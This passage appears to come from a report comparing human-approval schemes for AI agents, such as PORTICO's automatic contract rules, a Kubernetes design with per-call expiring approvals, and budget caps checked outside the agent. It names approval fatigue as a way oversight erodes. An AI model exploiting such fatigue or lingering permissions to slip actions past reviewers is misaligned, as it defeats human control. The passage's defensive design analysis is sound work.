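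Asking a person about everything else soon becomes impractical. If ten agents each make 40 requests a day and each request takes a minute to check, a day's requests take nearly seven hours. A busy person may start to approve requests without reading them, or approve whole sessions at once, which brings back the lingering permissions that PORTICO removes. Podala Narasimha names approval fatigue as a remaining risk and suggests measuring how many approvals each incident needs and how long they take.

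The Kubernetes design reduces approval requests by letting agents read and propose changes without asking. But each approval covers only one call with exact arguments, and it expires, so an agent making twenty similar changes in production needs twenty approvals. PORTICO avoids most such interruptions because its rules can grant a permission automatically. This shifts work to the people who write the contracts, and Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long writing them takes. Eight templates covered all 70 tasks in one collection, which suggests that operators could reuse much of the work for similar tasks.

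Operators can also ask people to approve an amount instead of each action. If a job needs hundreds of paid calls to an approved service, a person can set a $20 budget once, and software outside the agent's control can check every call against that budget.
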